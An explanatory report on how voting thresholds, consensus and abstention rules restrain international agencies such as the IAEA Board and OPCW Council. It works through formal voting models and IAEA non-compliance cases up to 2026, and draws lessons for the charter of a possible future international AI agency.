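# Supermajority and consensus rules as checks on international agencies, and on a future AI agency

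## What is a voting threshold, and how can it restrain an international agency?

A voting threshold is the amount of support a proposal needs before a body can adopt it. Governments set up international agencies by treaty, and member states make the agencies' important decisions by voting in a council or an assembly. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but a Board of Governors of 35 states (the Board) decides how to respond to their findings. An Executive Council of 41 states (the OPCW Council) has the same role at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). If too few states vote yes, the agency does not act, regardless of what its inspectors have found or what its director wants. This restraint is blunt, because a threshold sets how many governments must back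 a measure but does not test whether their reasons are good.

Several proposals would create a similar body for artificial intelligence, an "AI agency" with power to set limits on AI development, conduct inspections, or respond to violations. No such agency exists as of December 2026. Anyone drafting its charter would have to choose voting thresholds, and could learn from the long record of how different thresholds have worked at existing agencies.

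### The main rules

A simple majority means more votes for than against or, where the rule says so, more than half of all members. A supermajority is any requirement above that, most often two-thirds or three-quarters. Many bodies use both. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, the Board needs a two-thirds majority to set the budget, appoint the Director General, amend or suspend its own rules, and decide a few other procedural matters. Everything else takes a simple majority, and a tied vote fails.

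Some voting rules require a proposal to pass two tests, which is called a double majority. The best-known example is in the Council of the European Union (the EU Council), where ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU law. According to the Council's *How does the Council vote?*, most legislation needs the support of at least 15 states that together contain at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU calls this a qualified majority.

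Under a unanimity rule, a proposal fails if any member votes against it. Bodies differ in how they treat abstentions. The EU Council still requires unanimity for foreign policy, tax and a few other sensitive subjects, but a state can abstain without blocking the decision.

Consensus can look similar, but nobody votes. The chair puts a text to the room, and the body adopts it if no member formally objects. The United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4*, the part of the Law of the Sea Convention that creates an authority for deep-sea mining, defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection". Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, points out that silence is therefore enough, so a government that dislikes a text can let it pass without voting for it. Practice varies, and in the UN General Assembly an abstention can be enough to force a recorded vote.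 Lockwood Payton gives the example of a resolution on an IAEA report that went to a vote with 146 states in favour, none against and five abstaining.

A consensus rule gives a single objector a veto if the body has no way to vote when consensus fails. The OPCW's yearly conference of all members does have a way. Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the chair must put off any vote for 24 hours to seek consensus, after which the conference can decide by a two-thirds majority, so one objector can delay a decision by a day but not block it.

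### Who counts

A voting threshold consists of a fraction and the total it applies to, and drafters have two main options for that total. One is to count only members "present and voting", which means that only yes and no votes matter. The IAEA's rules, for example, treat governors who abstain as not voting. The other is to require a majority of all members, in which case abstentions and absences have the same effect as no votes.

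Take a body of 35 members in which 19 vote yes, 3 vote no, 11 abstain and 2 stay away. (The figures are those of one of the Board's votes on Iran.) The same show of hands gives different results under different rules:

| Rule | Yes votes needed | Result with 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, present and voting | 12 of 22 | Passes |
| Simple majority of all members | 18 of 35 | Passes |
| Two-thirds, present and voting | 15 of 22 | Passes |
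| Two-thirds of members present | 22 of 33 | Fails |
| Two-thirds of all members | 24 of 35 | Fails |
| Unanimity | No votes against | Fails |

The votes are the same in the third and fifth rows, but they are measured against different totals. The proposal has the support of 86% of members present and voting, well above two-thirds, but only 54% of all members, which is five votes short.

Parliamentary manuals tend to discourage rules that make an abstention count as a no. Washington State University (2023), in a memo on abstentions, quotes one manual that calls thresholds based on the number of members present "generally undesirable" because they take away a member's right to stay neutral. The objection is stronger when the threshold is based on all members, because then even an absence counts as a no. The OPCW Council nevertheless uses this kind of threshold, requiring two-thirds of all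 41 members, or 28 votes, for any decision of substance. FDD (2021), a memo from a Washington think tank, identified 38 OPCW member states that frequently abstain and argued that their abstentions make the two-thirds harder to reach.

The "present and voting" rule has its own weakness because it sets no minimum number of supporters. The Board can meet with two-thirds of its governors, or 24. If 23 of them abstained, a single yes vote would in principle carry a proposal. A less extreme case is quite possible, in which a dozen states decide something serious while the rest abstain. One remedy is to also require a minimum number of yes votes. In the assembly of the deep-sea mining authority, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of those present and voting, and the yes votes must also amount to a majority of the members taking part in the session.

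Each threshold also sets a blocking minority, the smallest number of members who can stop a decision. If a decision needs *q* yes votes, counted on all *n* members of a body, then any *n* − *q* + 1 members can block it by voting no, abstaining or being absent. The blocking minority is 12 in a body of 35 members that needs 24 votes, and 14 in the OPCW Council.

When only yes and no votes count, the size of the blocking minority depends on how many members take a side. To defeat a two-thirds motion, the opponents must number more than half the supporters. Blocking 19 yes votes takes 10 no votes, so in the example seven of the eleven abstainers would have had to openly vote against the proposal. This is much harder than abstaining for a government that would rather not offend either camp, and it is probably the main practical difference between the two ways of counting.

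Blocking minorities can also have their own rules. Under the EU's population test, three large states might together have enough people to block a law. The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* says that, to prevent this, a blocking minority must include at least four states, and that a proposal opposed by fewer than four passes whatever their population. Abstentions count as opposition here.

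### What happens when the vote fails

When members fail to reach the threshold, the outcome that applies is called the default, and it is usually the status quo. A 1977 United Nations legal memorandum gives an example. If a committee recommends that the General Assembly leave an item off its agenda, and the Assembly rejects the recommendation, the item is still not on the agenda. Rejecting a proposal does not adopt its opposite, so someone must propose adding the item and win that vote as well.

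Drafters can also use a reversed default, in which a measure takes effect unless a set majority stops it. Under the chemical weapons treaty, one member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW Council vote against it, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page. That is 31 votes of 41, so the inspection cannot be stopped if any 11 members decline to vote against it. If the treaty had required approval by the usual two-thirds majority, the requesting state would have needed 28 votes in favour.

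The strongest form is negative consensus, in which a measure passes unless every member agrees to reject it. The first draft of the Law of the Sea Convention came close to this. If the seabed authority's technical commission recommended a mining plan and a member still objected after conciliation, the plan was approved unless the council rejected it by consensus. The states behind the application were not counted in that consensus. Governments rewrote the council's voting rules in 1994, before mining began. The World Trade Organization (WTO) later used negative consensus for its trade rulings.

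Once the Board has adopted or rejected a proposal, it can reconsider the matter within four months only by a two-thirds vote. A decision that passed by 18 votes to 17 therefore becomes the new default, and reversing it during those months takes a larger majority than passing it did.

### From unanimity towards majority voting

Early international organisations made decisions unanimously, on the theory that nobody could bind a sovereign state against its will. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, traces the first majority votes to the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. These unions did narrow work, and their delegates were often specialists who minded losing a vote less than diplomats did.

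The Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) required decisions to have the agreement of every member represented at the meeting, though a majority could decide procedural matters and two-thirds of the Assembly could admit a new member. *The Future of the Covenant*, a pamphlet from the League's time, responds to the charge that unanimity "will paralyse the action of the League". It answers in part that when members brought a dispute to the League's council, the parties to the dispute could not block the council's recommendations, which needed only the agreement of everyone else on the council.

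In 1945 the founders of the United Nations moved much further from unanimity. Under Article 18 of the Charter, the General Assembly decides important questions, such as admitting or expelling a member, by two-thirds of those present and voting, and other questions by a simple majority. The five permanent members of the Security Council kept a veto, and a substantive decision there now needs nine of fifteen votes with none of the five opposed. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, founded at about the same time, instead gave richer states more votes. Gambardella, a French legal scholar, links the general move away from unanimity to the growing number of states taking part, which made the requirement that all agree one of the main reasons negotiations failed.

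Of 266 organisations in the period after the Second World War, only about 45% used majority voting, while 35% used unanimity and 20% weighted votes, according to Forethought. Organisations also vote less often than you would expect from their formal rules. By Lockwood Payton's count, the General Assembly adopts roughly three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote, although the Charter does not mention consensus. She argues that this is because states that expect to lose votes push for consensus, whether or not they are great powers. States still bargain knowing what the result of a vote would be.

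### Abusive decisions and paralysis

Two fears recur in this history. One is the abusive decision, which harms a member or outsiders without good grounds or for ends outside the agency's mandate. For example, a majority might brand a rival a violator on thin evidence. The other is paralysis, when the agency fails to take a warranted decision, or takes it too late to matter, because the required majority was missing. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes argue that the trouble with existing systems stems less from great-power politics than from the difficulty of designing a rule that guards against both, permitting efficient decisions while protecting members' legitimate interests.

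Strictly speaking, a higher threshold only makes the default more likely. Whether that protects anyone depends on what the default is. Raising the threshold therefore does not always reduce abuses and increase paralysis, and lowering it does not always do the reverse, although economists have built a model of costs on roughly that idea.

Suppose a 35-member board is deciding whether to condemn a state, and its founders raise the requirement from 18 votes to 24. The board will condemn fewer innocent states, but more guilty ones will escape. This may be a good trade if the board can return to the matter next year with little lost. But if the guilty state is doing serious damage in the meantime, people outside the board suffer the harm, which may be greater than any a wrongful condemnation would have caused.

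Now suppose the board restricted a state some years ago, the grounds for the restriction have gone, and the board must decide whether to lift it. Raising the requirement to 24 votes lets any 12 members keep the unjustified measure in force. This makes the board more paralysed and also leaves the state worse treated. A higher threshold reduces the danger of unfair treatment in exchange for more paralysis only when doing nothing is the safe outcome.

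An AI agency would face both situations, because its decisions would have quite different defaults:

| Decision | What holds if the vote fails |
|---|---|
| Setting limits on AI training | Developers carry on under the existing rules |
| Ordering an inspection | Inspectors stay out |
| Finding a violation | The accused state keeps its good standing |
| Imposing a penalty | The state goes unpunished |
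| Lifting a restriction | The restriction stays |
| Appointing the agency's head | The post falls vacant, or the previous head stays on |
| Passing a budget | Spending stops, or continues at the old level if the charter allows |

In the first four rows, a high threshold protects the state or company that the agency wants to act against. This is welcome if the accusation is false or the proposed limit is a pretext, but dangerous if the training run really is hazardous. In the fifth row, a high threshold protects the restriction. In the last two, it mostly gives a minority bargaining power, since an agency without a head or a budget cannot take any of the actions in the other rows. The IAEA requires a two-thirds majority for decisions on its budget and its Director General, but only a simple majority of those voting to find that a state has broken its nuclear commitments.

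## What does theory say about how high a threshold should be?

Most theory on this question starts from a model that the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock published in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which proposals will come up. The person expects external costs, which are the losses they suffer when the group decides against their interests, and decision-making costs, which are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement.

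Both costs depend on how many members must agree. External costs are highest when any member can commit the whole group. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, any resident of a town can order repairs to their own street at the taxpayers' expense, so the town spends far too much on streets. External costs fall as the threshold rises, and they reach zero at unanimity because members won't agree to a decision that harms them.

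Decision-making costs rise with the threshold, slowly at first. When the threshold is low and one member demands too much for a vote, the others can turn to someone else. Near unanimity they have few or no alternatives, so a member can gain by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in a large group the cost of bargaining might approach infinity, if you include the good bargains that are never made. If *C*(*k*) is the external cost when *k* members must agree, and *D*(*k*) is the decision-making cost, the best threshold is the *k* that minimizes *C*(*k*) + *D*(*k*).

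The main practical lesson of Buchanan and Tullock's model is that different decisions need different thresholds. They expected people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could severely harm a member, such as changes to property rights, but to accept a much lower threshold for ordinary public services. The model does not imply any particular fraction, such as one-half or two-thirds.

Posner and Sykes applied the same reasoning to international organisations, with "exploitation costs" in place of external costs. According to Forethought, they also considered how much the members' interests differ and how much weight members give to the future. They predicted lower thresholds among similar states, which have less to fear from one another, and among patient states, which tend to be richer. But they preferred quadratic voting, in which a member can buy extra votes at a price that rises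 with the square of the number bought. A state that cared intensely about a question could outweigh several that hardly cared. They conceded that the idea might be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

The best threshold depends a good deal on the exact shape of the curves. Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013), in *The Value of Formalism*, replaced Buchanan and Tullock's freehand curves with simulations. In one, a proposal tends to hurt 35 of 100 voters, help another 35 and leave 30 about even. A typical voter's expected loss stays level until the threshold reaches about 45 votes, then drops steeply, and is close to zero above 55. In this case, a 60% rule protects people about as well as unanimity does. But that result depends on the even split between winners and losers. If a proposal would benefit 80 voters at the expense of the other 20, the 20 can block it only if the threshold is at least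 81 votes.

Dougherty and colleagues also found cases in which a higher threshold made the losers worse off. If successive versions of a proposal treat one group more and more harshly, an early, mild version passes under a low threshold, but under a middling threshold it fails and a harsher version passes later. They also report the economist Dennis Mueller's argument for a threshold of about 64%. Under a simple majority, option A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, so the group may never settle on one option. Under certain assumptions about what voters want, a 64% rule prevents such cycles.

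### Veto players

A count of votes leaves out members' preferences, which Tsebelis (1995) put at the centre of his analysis in *Decision Making in Political Systems*. He defined a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Every member is a veto player under unanimity, while under a supermajority rule no single state is, but a blocking minority that votes together has the same power.

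Suppose an agency makes 10 inspections a year in each member state, and three veto players would like 14, 16 and 20. Each will accept any number closer to its ideal than 10 is, so the first accepts any increase up to 18, the second up to 22 and the third up to 30. All three can therefore agree on any increase up to 18. If a fourth veto player wants 12, it will accept no more than 14, so all four can agree only on increases up to 14. If a fifth wants 8, no change can pass.

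An extra veto either narrows the set of changes that can pass or leaves it the same. A newcomer that wanted 18 inspections would have made no difference, because it would accept everything the first three could agree on. A few members who disagree widely can therefore block more changes than many members who want similar things. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the prevailing view that more veto players make a political system better at keeping its commitments but worse at adapting to events. For an agency that has to keep up with a changing technology, the loss of adaptability would matter more.

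### Catching cheats and sparing the innocent

The models so far concern what members want. When an agency decides whether a state has broken its commitments, members must also judge a question of fact, and they can get it wrong.

Take a board of 15 members that must judge whether a state is cheating. Each member judges correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and votes accordingly. The probability that at least *k* of them vote to condemn is

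P(at least *k*) = Σ C(15, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(15 − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = 15

Here C(15, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of 15, and *p* is the chance that any one member votes to condemn, which is 0.7 if the state is cheating and 0.3 if it is innocent. For example, the term for exactly eight votes against a cheating state is 6,435 × 0.7^8 × 0.3^7, or about 0.081.

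| Votes needed | Cheats condemned | Innocent states condemned |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 5% |
| 9 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 72% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 30% | 0.01% |
| 15 | 0.5% | Almost zero |

The first steps above a simple majority add much more protection for innocent states than later ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 accusations, half of them true, raising the threshold from 8 votes to 10 spares about 23 innocent states and lets about 114 more cheats escape, or five for each innocent state spared. Raising it from 10 to 12 spares fewer than two more innocent states and lets another 212 cheats escape.

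The balance depends heavily on how many accusations are true. If only 100 of the 1,000 are true, a simple majority catches 95 cheats and condemns 45 innocent states, so about a third of its condemnations are mistakes. Requiring 10 votes cuts the mistakes to about three and still catches 72 cheats. A two-thirds rule therefore looks much better in a body that hears many false accusations.

Better evidence helps more than any change of threshold because it lowers both error rates at once, which a voting rule cannot do. This is part of the case for good inspectors. If each member is right 80% of the time instead of 70%, the 10-vote rule catches 94% of cheats and condemns about one innocent state in 9,000.

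### Members who think about when their vote matters

The table assumes that every member votes only on its own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) found in *Convicting the Innocent* that if jurors vote strategically instead, a jury could convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under a lower threshold.

Under unanimity, one member's vote changes the result only if the other 14 have all voted to condemn. A member with weak evidence of innocence can reason that, if its vote matters, the other 14 must have seen evidence of guilt and are probably right, so it votes to condemn too. If every member always did this, a unanimous vote would provide no information about guilt, and members would go back to relying on their own evidence. In equilibrium, members whose evidence points to innocence therefore vote to condemn some of the time.

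Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and that members of the 15-member board think the two errors equally bad. Let *s* be the probability that a member who sees evidence of innocence still votes to condemn. Each member then votes to condemn a cheat with probability 0.7 + 0.3*s*, and an innocent state with probability 0.3 + 0.7*s*. Under unanimity, a member who sees evidence of innocence has no preference between the two votes when the first probability divided by the second, raised to the 14th power, equals 7/3. This makes *s* about 0.86. It falls to 0.18 when the rule requires 10 votes, and to zero when it requires 8.

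| Votes needed | Cheats condemned by strategic members | Innocent states condemned by strategic members |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 86% | 6% |
| 15 | 52% | 21% |

Unanimity is now worse than a simple majority on both counts, and the 10-vote rule has lost its advantage. Under unanimity, adding members raises the share of innocent states condemned, from 14% with three members to 19% with six, and towards 23% as the board grows further. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the term "Jury Paradox" for the fact that this error does not vanish in large groups.

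Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six people had to guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each person privately drew one ball, whose colour pointed to the right jar 70% of the time. The group then voted by simple majority or by unanimity. Under unanimity, the group chose the jar that stood for guilt only if everyone voted for it.

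Under unanimity, many people voted against their own evidence, as the theory predicts. In groups of three, they did so a little over a third of the time, about as often as predicted. In groups of six, they did so just under half the time, compared with a predicted 65%. Partly for this reason, groups wrongly "convicted" less often under unanimity than under a simple majority, the opposite of what the theory implied. The experiment supports the theory's account of how individuals vote more than its warning about group verdicts.

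A second reply is that jurors and diplomats talk before they vote. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) showed that if members have similar standards of proof and can hold a straw poll first, they have good reason to report their evidence honestly. They then all have the same information and vote the same way. On the 15-member board, a unanimity rule would then produce the same 95% and 5% as a simple majority. Some groups in the jar experiment held such a poll, and people mostly revealed the colour of their ball.

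Coughlan's result depends on members wanting the same thing, but an ally of the accused state has good reason to understate its own evidence. Feddersen later studied how different voting rules affect discussion, and told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought."

I doubt that governments often reason like Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors.

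Their votes are public, and they have to answer to allies and to people at home for how they vote, even when one vote doesn't change the outcome. That pressure creates a different problem for the calculation.

### Blocs

States on an agency's board often vote in groups, which breaks the assumption that members judge independently. Suppose the 15 members form three blocs of five, and each bloc follows a leader who is right 70% of the time, so the board has only three judgements to go on. Or suppose five members always vote to condemn a rival, or never vote to condemn a friend, while the other ten judge independently as before.

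| Board | 8 votes needed: cheats / innocent condemned | 10 votes needed: cheats / innocent condemned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 independent members | 95% / 5% | 72% / 0.4% |
| Three blocs of five | 78% / 22% | 78% / 22% |
| Five always condemn | 99.8% / 62% | 95% / 15% |
| Five never condemn | 38% / 0.2% | 3% / almost zero |

With three blocs, moving from 8 votes to 10 changes nothing, because both thresholds require two blocs, which together have 10 votes. The last two rows favor different thresholds, because a hostile bloc makes a simple majority dangerous for innocent states, while a protective bloc makes a two-thirds rule almost useless against cheats. Drafters who expect both kinds of bloc cannot rely on the threshold alone, and also have to consider who sits on the board and whether the accused state's rivals and friends should vote.

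Even a unanimous vote can be a bad sign. *When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on courts that someone may have captured through bribery or intimidation, points out that a captured court and an honest one are hardest to tell apart when every judge agrees. A few dissenting votes are evidence that the judges were free to dissent. The paper uses this to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal.

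### Who will comply

The models discussed so far assume that a vote that passes takes effect, but international agencies usually cannot force a government to carry out a decision it voted against. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, argued that this lack of enforcement explains why so many organisations use unanimity, which is hard to explain with models that assume enforcement.

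In the main version of their model, a measure works only if every member carries it out. Suppose there are 15 members, and each supporter of a measure gains 4 from it while each opponent loses 7. With 10 supporters, the gains total 40 and the losses 35, so the measure is worth adopting. With 9 supporters, the gains total 36 and the losses 42, so it is not. If someone could enforce the result, the best threshold would be 10 votes.

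Without enforcement, each of the five outvoted members can save itself a loss of 7 by refusing to go along. It will comply only if continued cooperation is worth more to it than that, or in symbols, if

*L* ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × *U*

*L* is the loss from complying, and *U* is what an average future decision is worth to a member. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that governments give to the next decision compared with the present one. It is higher when governments are stable and the organisation makes decisions often. If each member has a 70% chance of favouring any given measure, *U* is about 0.96, and outvoted members comply only if δ is at least 0.88.

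Raising the threshold to 12 votes as a compromise would make compliance harder. An outvoted member still loses 7, but the organisation acts less often and is worth less to everyone, so δ must now be at least 0.91. Unanimity removes the temptation to defect, because no member ever has to act against its own interests. In their 2003 working version, Maggi and Morelli show that the best workable rule is therefore either the ideal threshold or unanimity, never a threshold in between. But unanimity can greatly reduce the organisation's value. In this example, it makes an average decision worth only 0.02 to each member, about a fiftieth of its value under the 10-vote rule, because 15 members hardly ever all agree.

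The model predicts unanimity in smaller organisations and on high-stakes subjects, where members are most tempted to defect. There is some evidence for both. Forethought reports that, among roughly 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, small organisations and security organisations were more likely to use unanimity. But Buchanan and Tullock's model also predicts strict rules where members could suffer severe harm, so we cannot tell from the security finding which explanation is right.

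Maggi and Morelli assume that members are equally powerful when the members choose the rule. They suggest that if some members have less to lose from a breakdown, the best rule may give a veto only to them. *Optimal voting rules for international organizations* (2022) extends this kind of model to countries that differ in income and military power.

The compliance argument matters more for decisions that outvoted governments must help carry out. An outvoted government can keep trading with the target of sanctions, for example, or ignore common limits on a technology. A finding that a state has cheated requires nothing further from the losing side once the vote passes. For measures that work without full participation, Maggi and Morelli find that the fallback is a "coalition of the willing", in which only the states that voted yes take part.

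### The advantage of the status quo

Some political theorists object to supermajorities in principle. Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many*, argues that they favour the status quo and the people who benefit from it. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, in a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single change of vote break a tie. Any supermajority rule fails to treat both options alike.

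Drafters may want a board to treat the two options differently when it votes on an accusation, because presuming innocence requires it. Schwartzberg's objection is stronger when the status quo deserves no special protection, as in a choice between two technical standards, or when the status quo is doing harm.

Posner replies in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many* that Schwartzberg accepts the need for some bias towards the status quo, since people need to be able to plan their lives, and merely produces it by other means. For constitutional amendments, she would require a legislature to pass the change by majority vote twice, with time in between, followed by ratification.

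Applied to the 15-member board, her alternative requires 8 votes to condemn a state on two separate occasions. If members judge fresh and independent evidence the second time, the board condemns 90% of cheats and 0.25% of innocent states. The single 10-vote rule condemns only 72% of cheats and slightly more than 0.25% of innocent states. But if both votes rest on the same evidence, members will probably repeat their mistakes, and the second vote will add little except delay.

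## How does the IAEA Board decide, and has consensus restrained it?

Under Article VI.E of the agency's founding Statute, IAEA (1956), the Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. The article requires a two-thirds majority only for the size of the budget. The Board added the other exceptions, such as the appointment of the Director General, who heads the staff, in Rule 36 of its own rules.

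The Board needs only a simple majority, even for its gravest decisions. Most states have a safeguards agreement with the agency, which lets inspectors check their nuclear material. If the Board concludes that a state has broken its agreement, it finds the state in "non-compliance" and can then report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

A resolution against Iran does not need two-thirds of the Board, though people sometimes say it does. The mistake is easy to make because every finding of non-compliance that went to a vote won at least two-thirds of the votes cast. The closest was the 2011 finding against Syria, which passed by 17 votes to 6, or 74%. The Board could introduce a two-thirds requirement at any time, because the IAEA's Rule 37 lets a simple majority add a new category of question to the two-thirds list.

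The rules do little to slow the Board down. Any member can call a meeting, normally on 72 hours' notice, and the chair can shorten the notice in exceptional circumstances. Governors should receive a draft resolution by the day before they discuss it. In theory, one government could request a meeting on a Monday and the Board could adopt a finding against another government by Thursday.

### The Vienna spirit

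In practice, governors try to avoid voting, a habit that diplomats call the "Vienna spirit". Fyhr (2024), a Finnish diplomat in Vienna writing in a personal capacity, describes it in *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development* as a constructive approach to negotiation and a search for consensus, common to the UN organisations there. Fyhr says that the custom has come under growing strain in the last few years and that votes are now more frequent. The Board still normally agrees the budget by consensus.

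Sponsors who cannot get consensus on a resolution can still call a vote, so a few dissenting governments can delay it and soften its wording but cannot stop a determined majority.

The North Korean case of 1993 went through both stages. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) recounts how inspectors found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. In February the Director General, Hans Blix, asked the Board to back a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and governors saw American satellite pictures at a closed meeting. Brazil, China, India and Russia resisted. The Board then unanimously adopted a text that called for access to the sites and referred to "significant inconsistencies", but did not directly accuse North Korea of anything.

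North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Blix reported non-compliance on 31 March, and the Board voted the next day, with 28 in favour, 2 against and 4 abstaining. The attempt at consensus had delayed the vote by about five weeks.

### Six findings under one rule

By the time of Findlay's study, the Board had found six states in non-compliance. The table lists votes for, against and abstaining, in that order. Delays are counted from the event that made each case public. These events differ, so the delays are only roughly comparable.

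| State | What opened the case | Finding | Vote | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Security Council resolution after the Gulf War, April 1991 | July 1991 | 31–1–3 | 3 months |
| Romania | New government's disclosure, April 1992 | June 1992 | No vote; chair's statement | 2 months |
| North Korea | First inspections, May 1992 | April 1993 | 28–2–4 | 10 months |
| Libya | Its leader's announcement, December 2003 | March 2004 | No tally given | 3 months |
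| Iran | Opposition group's allegations, August 2002 | September 2005 | 22–1–12 | 37 months |
| Syria | Israel's bombing of a building, September 2007 | June 2011 | 17–6–11 | 45 months |

The voting rule was the same in all six cases, so it cannot explain why some took three months and others more than three years. The Board acted quickly when few governments disputed the facts. Romania's new government volunteered that its predecessor had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium, and Libya gave up its programme voluntarily. The Board reported both cases to the Security Council "for information purposes", a phrase that is not in the Statute. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council had already ordered it to disarm. Iraq was a member of the Board at the time and cast the only vote against the finding.

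In Iran's case, bargaining took up most of the time. The United States wanted a finding as early as June 2003, but France, Germany and the United Kingdom preferred to negotiate. That October, Iran promised them it would accept wider inspections and suspend uranium enrichment, which makes fuel for reactors or, taken further, for bombs. The deal collapsed, and in November 2004 they agreed on another. Iran renewed the suspension on condition that the three countries would not support reporting Iran to the Security Council.

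Meanwhile the Board passed resolutions that deplored Iran's "breaches" but did not find Iran in non-compliance. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, also avoided that term in his reports, saying he did not want to prejudge the Board's decision. He recalled that the March 2004 resolution, which passed by consensus, had pleased both the Americans and the Iranians.

By September 2005 a new Iranian government had resumed work on uranium, and the Europeans had lost patience. Their draft resolution would have reported Iran to the Security Council at once. Russia and China objected, and the sponsors removed that part, although neither country had a veto on the Board. The resolution, which still found Iran in non-compliance, then passed by 22 votes to 1, with Venezuela against. The Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, by 27 votes to 3.

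This is the best evidence that seeking consensus has restrained the Board. It delayed the report to the Security Council by more than four months, and it probably helped delay the finding as well. The delay had some value, because Iran accepted the wider inspections during that time and they turned up new information. Iran ended the inspections as soon as the Board reported it to the Council.

Syria's case was slow for a different reason. Israel had destroyed the building, Syria had cleared the site, and neither government would give the agency the information it wanted. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor, and the Board acted 16 days later. Russia voted against, arguing that a site that no longer existed could not threaten anyone. Only 17 of 35 governors voted yes, so the Board's finding would have failed by one vote if the rule had required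 a majority of all members.

### Is the Board becoming more political?

Findlay notes that the yes votes fell from 31 over Iraq to 28, 22 and then 17 over Syria, and calls this stark evidence of a growing "politicization" of the Board. Four votes are a small sample, however, and they leave out the 2006 decision to report Iran, which received 27 yes votes. In June 2022, 30 governors backed a resolution on Iran. The strength of the evidence also varied. Iraq's guilt was clear by July 1991, while the Syrian finding was a judgement of probability about a building that nobody could inspect any longer. Some governors may have abstained over Syria because the case was weaker.

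The case in which the Board made no finding is better evidence that politics influenced it. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium and, years earlier, had experimented with separating plutonium, without telling the agency. ElBaradei called this "a matter of serious concern". The American ambassador, whose government was pressing for action against Iran, argued that South Korea's violation was not worth reporting to the Security Council. The Board adopted no resolution, and its chair summed up the discussion. Pierre Goldschmidt, then the agency's head of safeguards, thought South Korea was clearly in non-compliance. He later called the outcome an "unfortunate precedent" and said it was partly politically motivated.

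The Board had grounds to be lenient with South Korea, since the quantities were tiny and the country had admitted to them. But Romania had also admitted to a similarly tiny quantity, and the Board had found it in non-compliance. A voting threshold does not prevent such uneven treatment, because no government has to put a friend's case to a vote.

The rules also don't say how a case ends. The Board never formally declared Iraq back in compliance, and in 2009 the agency's legal adviser told American officials that there was no set process for closing a case. In March 2010 the Director General helped Iraq by sending the Security Council a letter praising its cooperation. The Council lifted its weapons-related sanctions on Iraq that December, more than 19 years after the finding.

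### The votes on Iran, and a recount

The Board's later dispute with Iran began when inspectors found traces of uranium at sites Iran had not declared. The Board has voted on the dispute repeatedly since 2022, and Iran has often retaliated. USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) reports that after the November 2022 vote, Iran began enriching uranium to 60% (weapons need about 90%) at a second site, deep under a mountain. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time. Jones's *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations* (2025) reports that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant.

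Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites later that month, and Iran stopped letting inspectors into the damaged ones. In November 2025 the Board demanded full cooperation. Iran then formally cancelled an agreement on resuming those inspections (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Newsday reported a similar demand from the Board in June 2026. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy 2026).

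The table lists these votes along with those of 2005 and 2006. The last column recounts each one as if the Board needed two-thirds of all its members (24 votes), as the OPCW Council does.

| Date | What the resolution did | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | If 24 were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Found non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | 0 | Fails by 2 |
| February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | 0 | Passes |
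| June 2022 | Called for urgent cooperation | 30 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Passes |
| November 2022 | Called cooperation "essential and urgent" | 26 | 2 | 5 | 2 | Passes |
| June 2024 | Repeated the call | 20 | 2 | 12 | 1 | Fails by 4 |
| November 2024 | Asked for a full report on the case | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 | Fails by 5 |
| June 2025 | Found non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 | Fails by 5 |
| November 2025 | Demanded access and information | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 | Fails by 5 |
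| June 2026 | Demanded access and information | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 | Fails by 3 |
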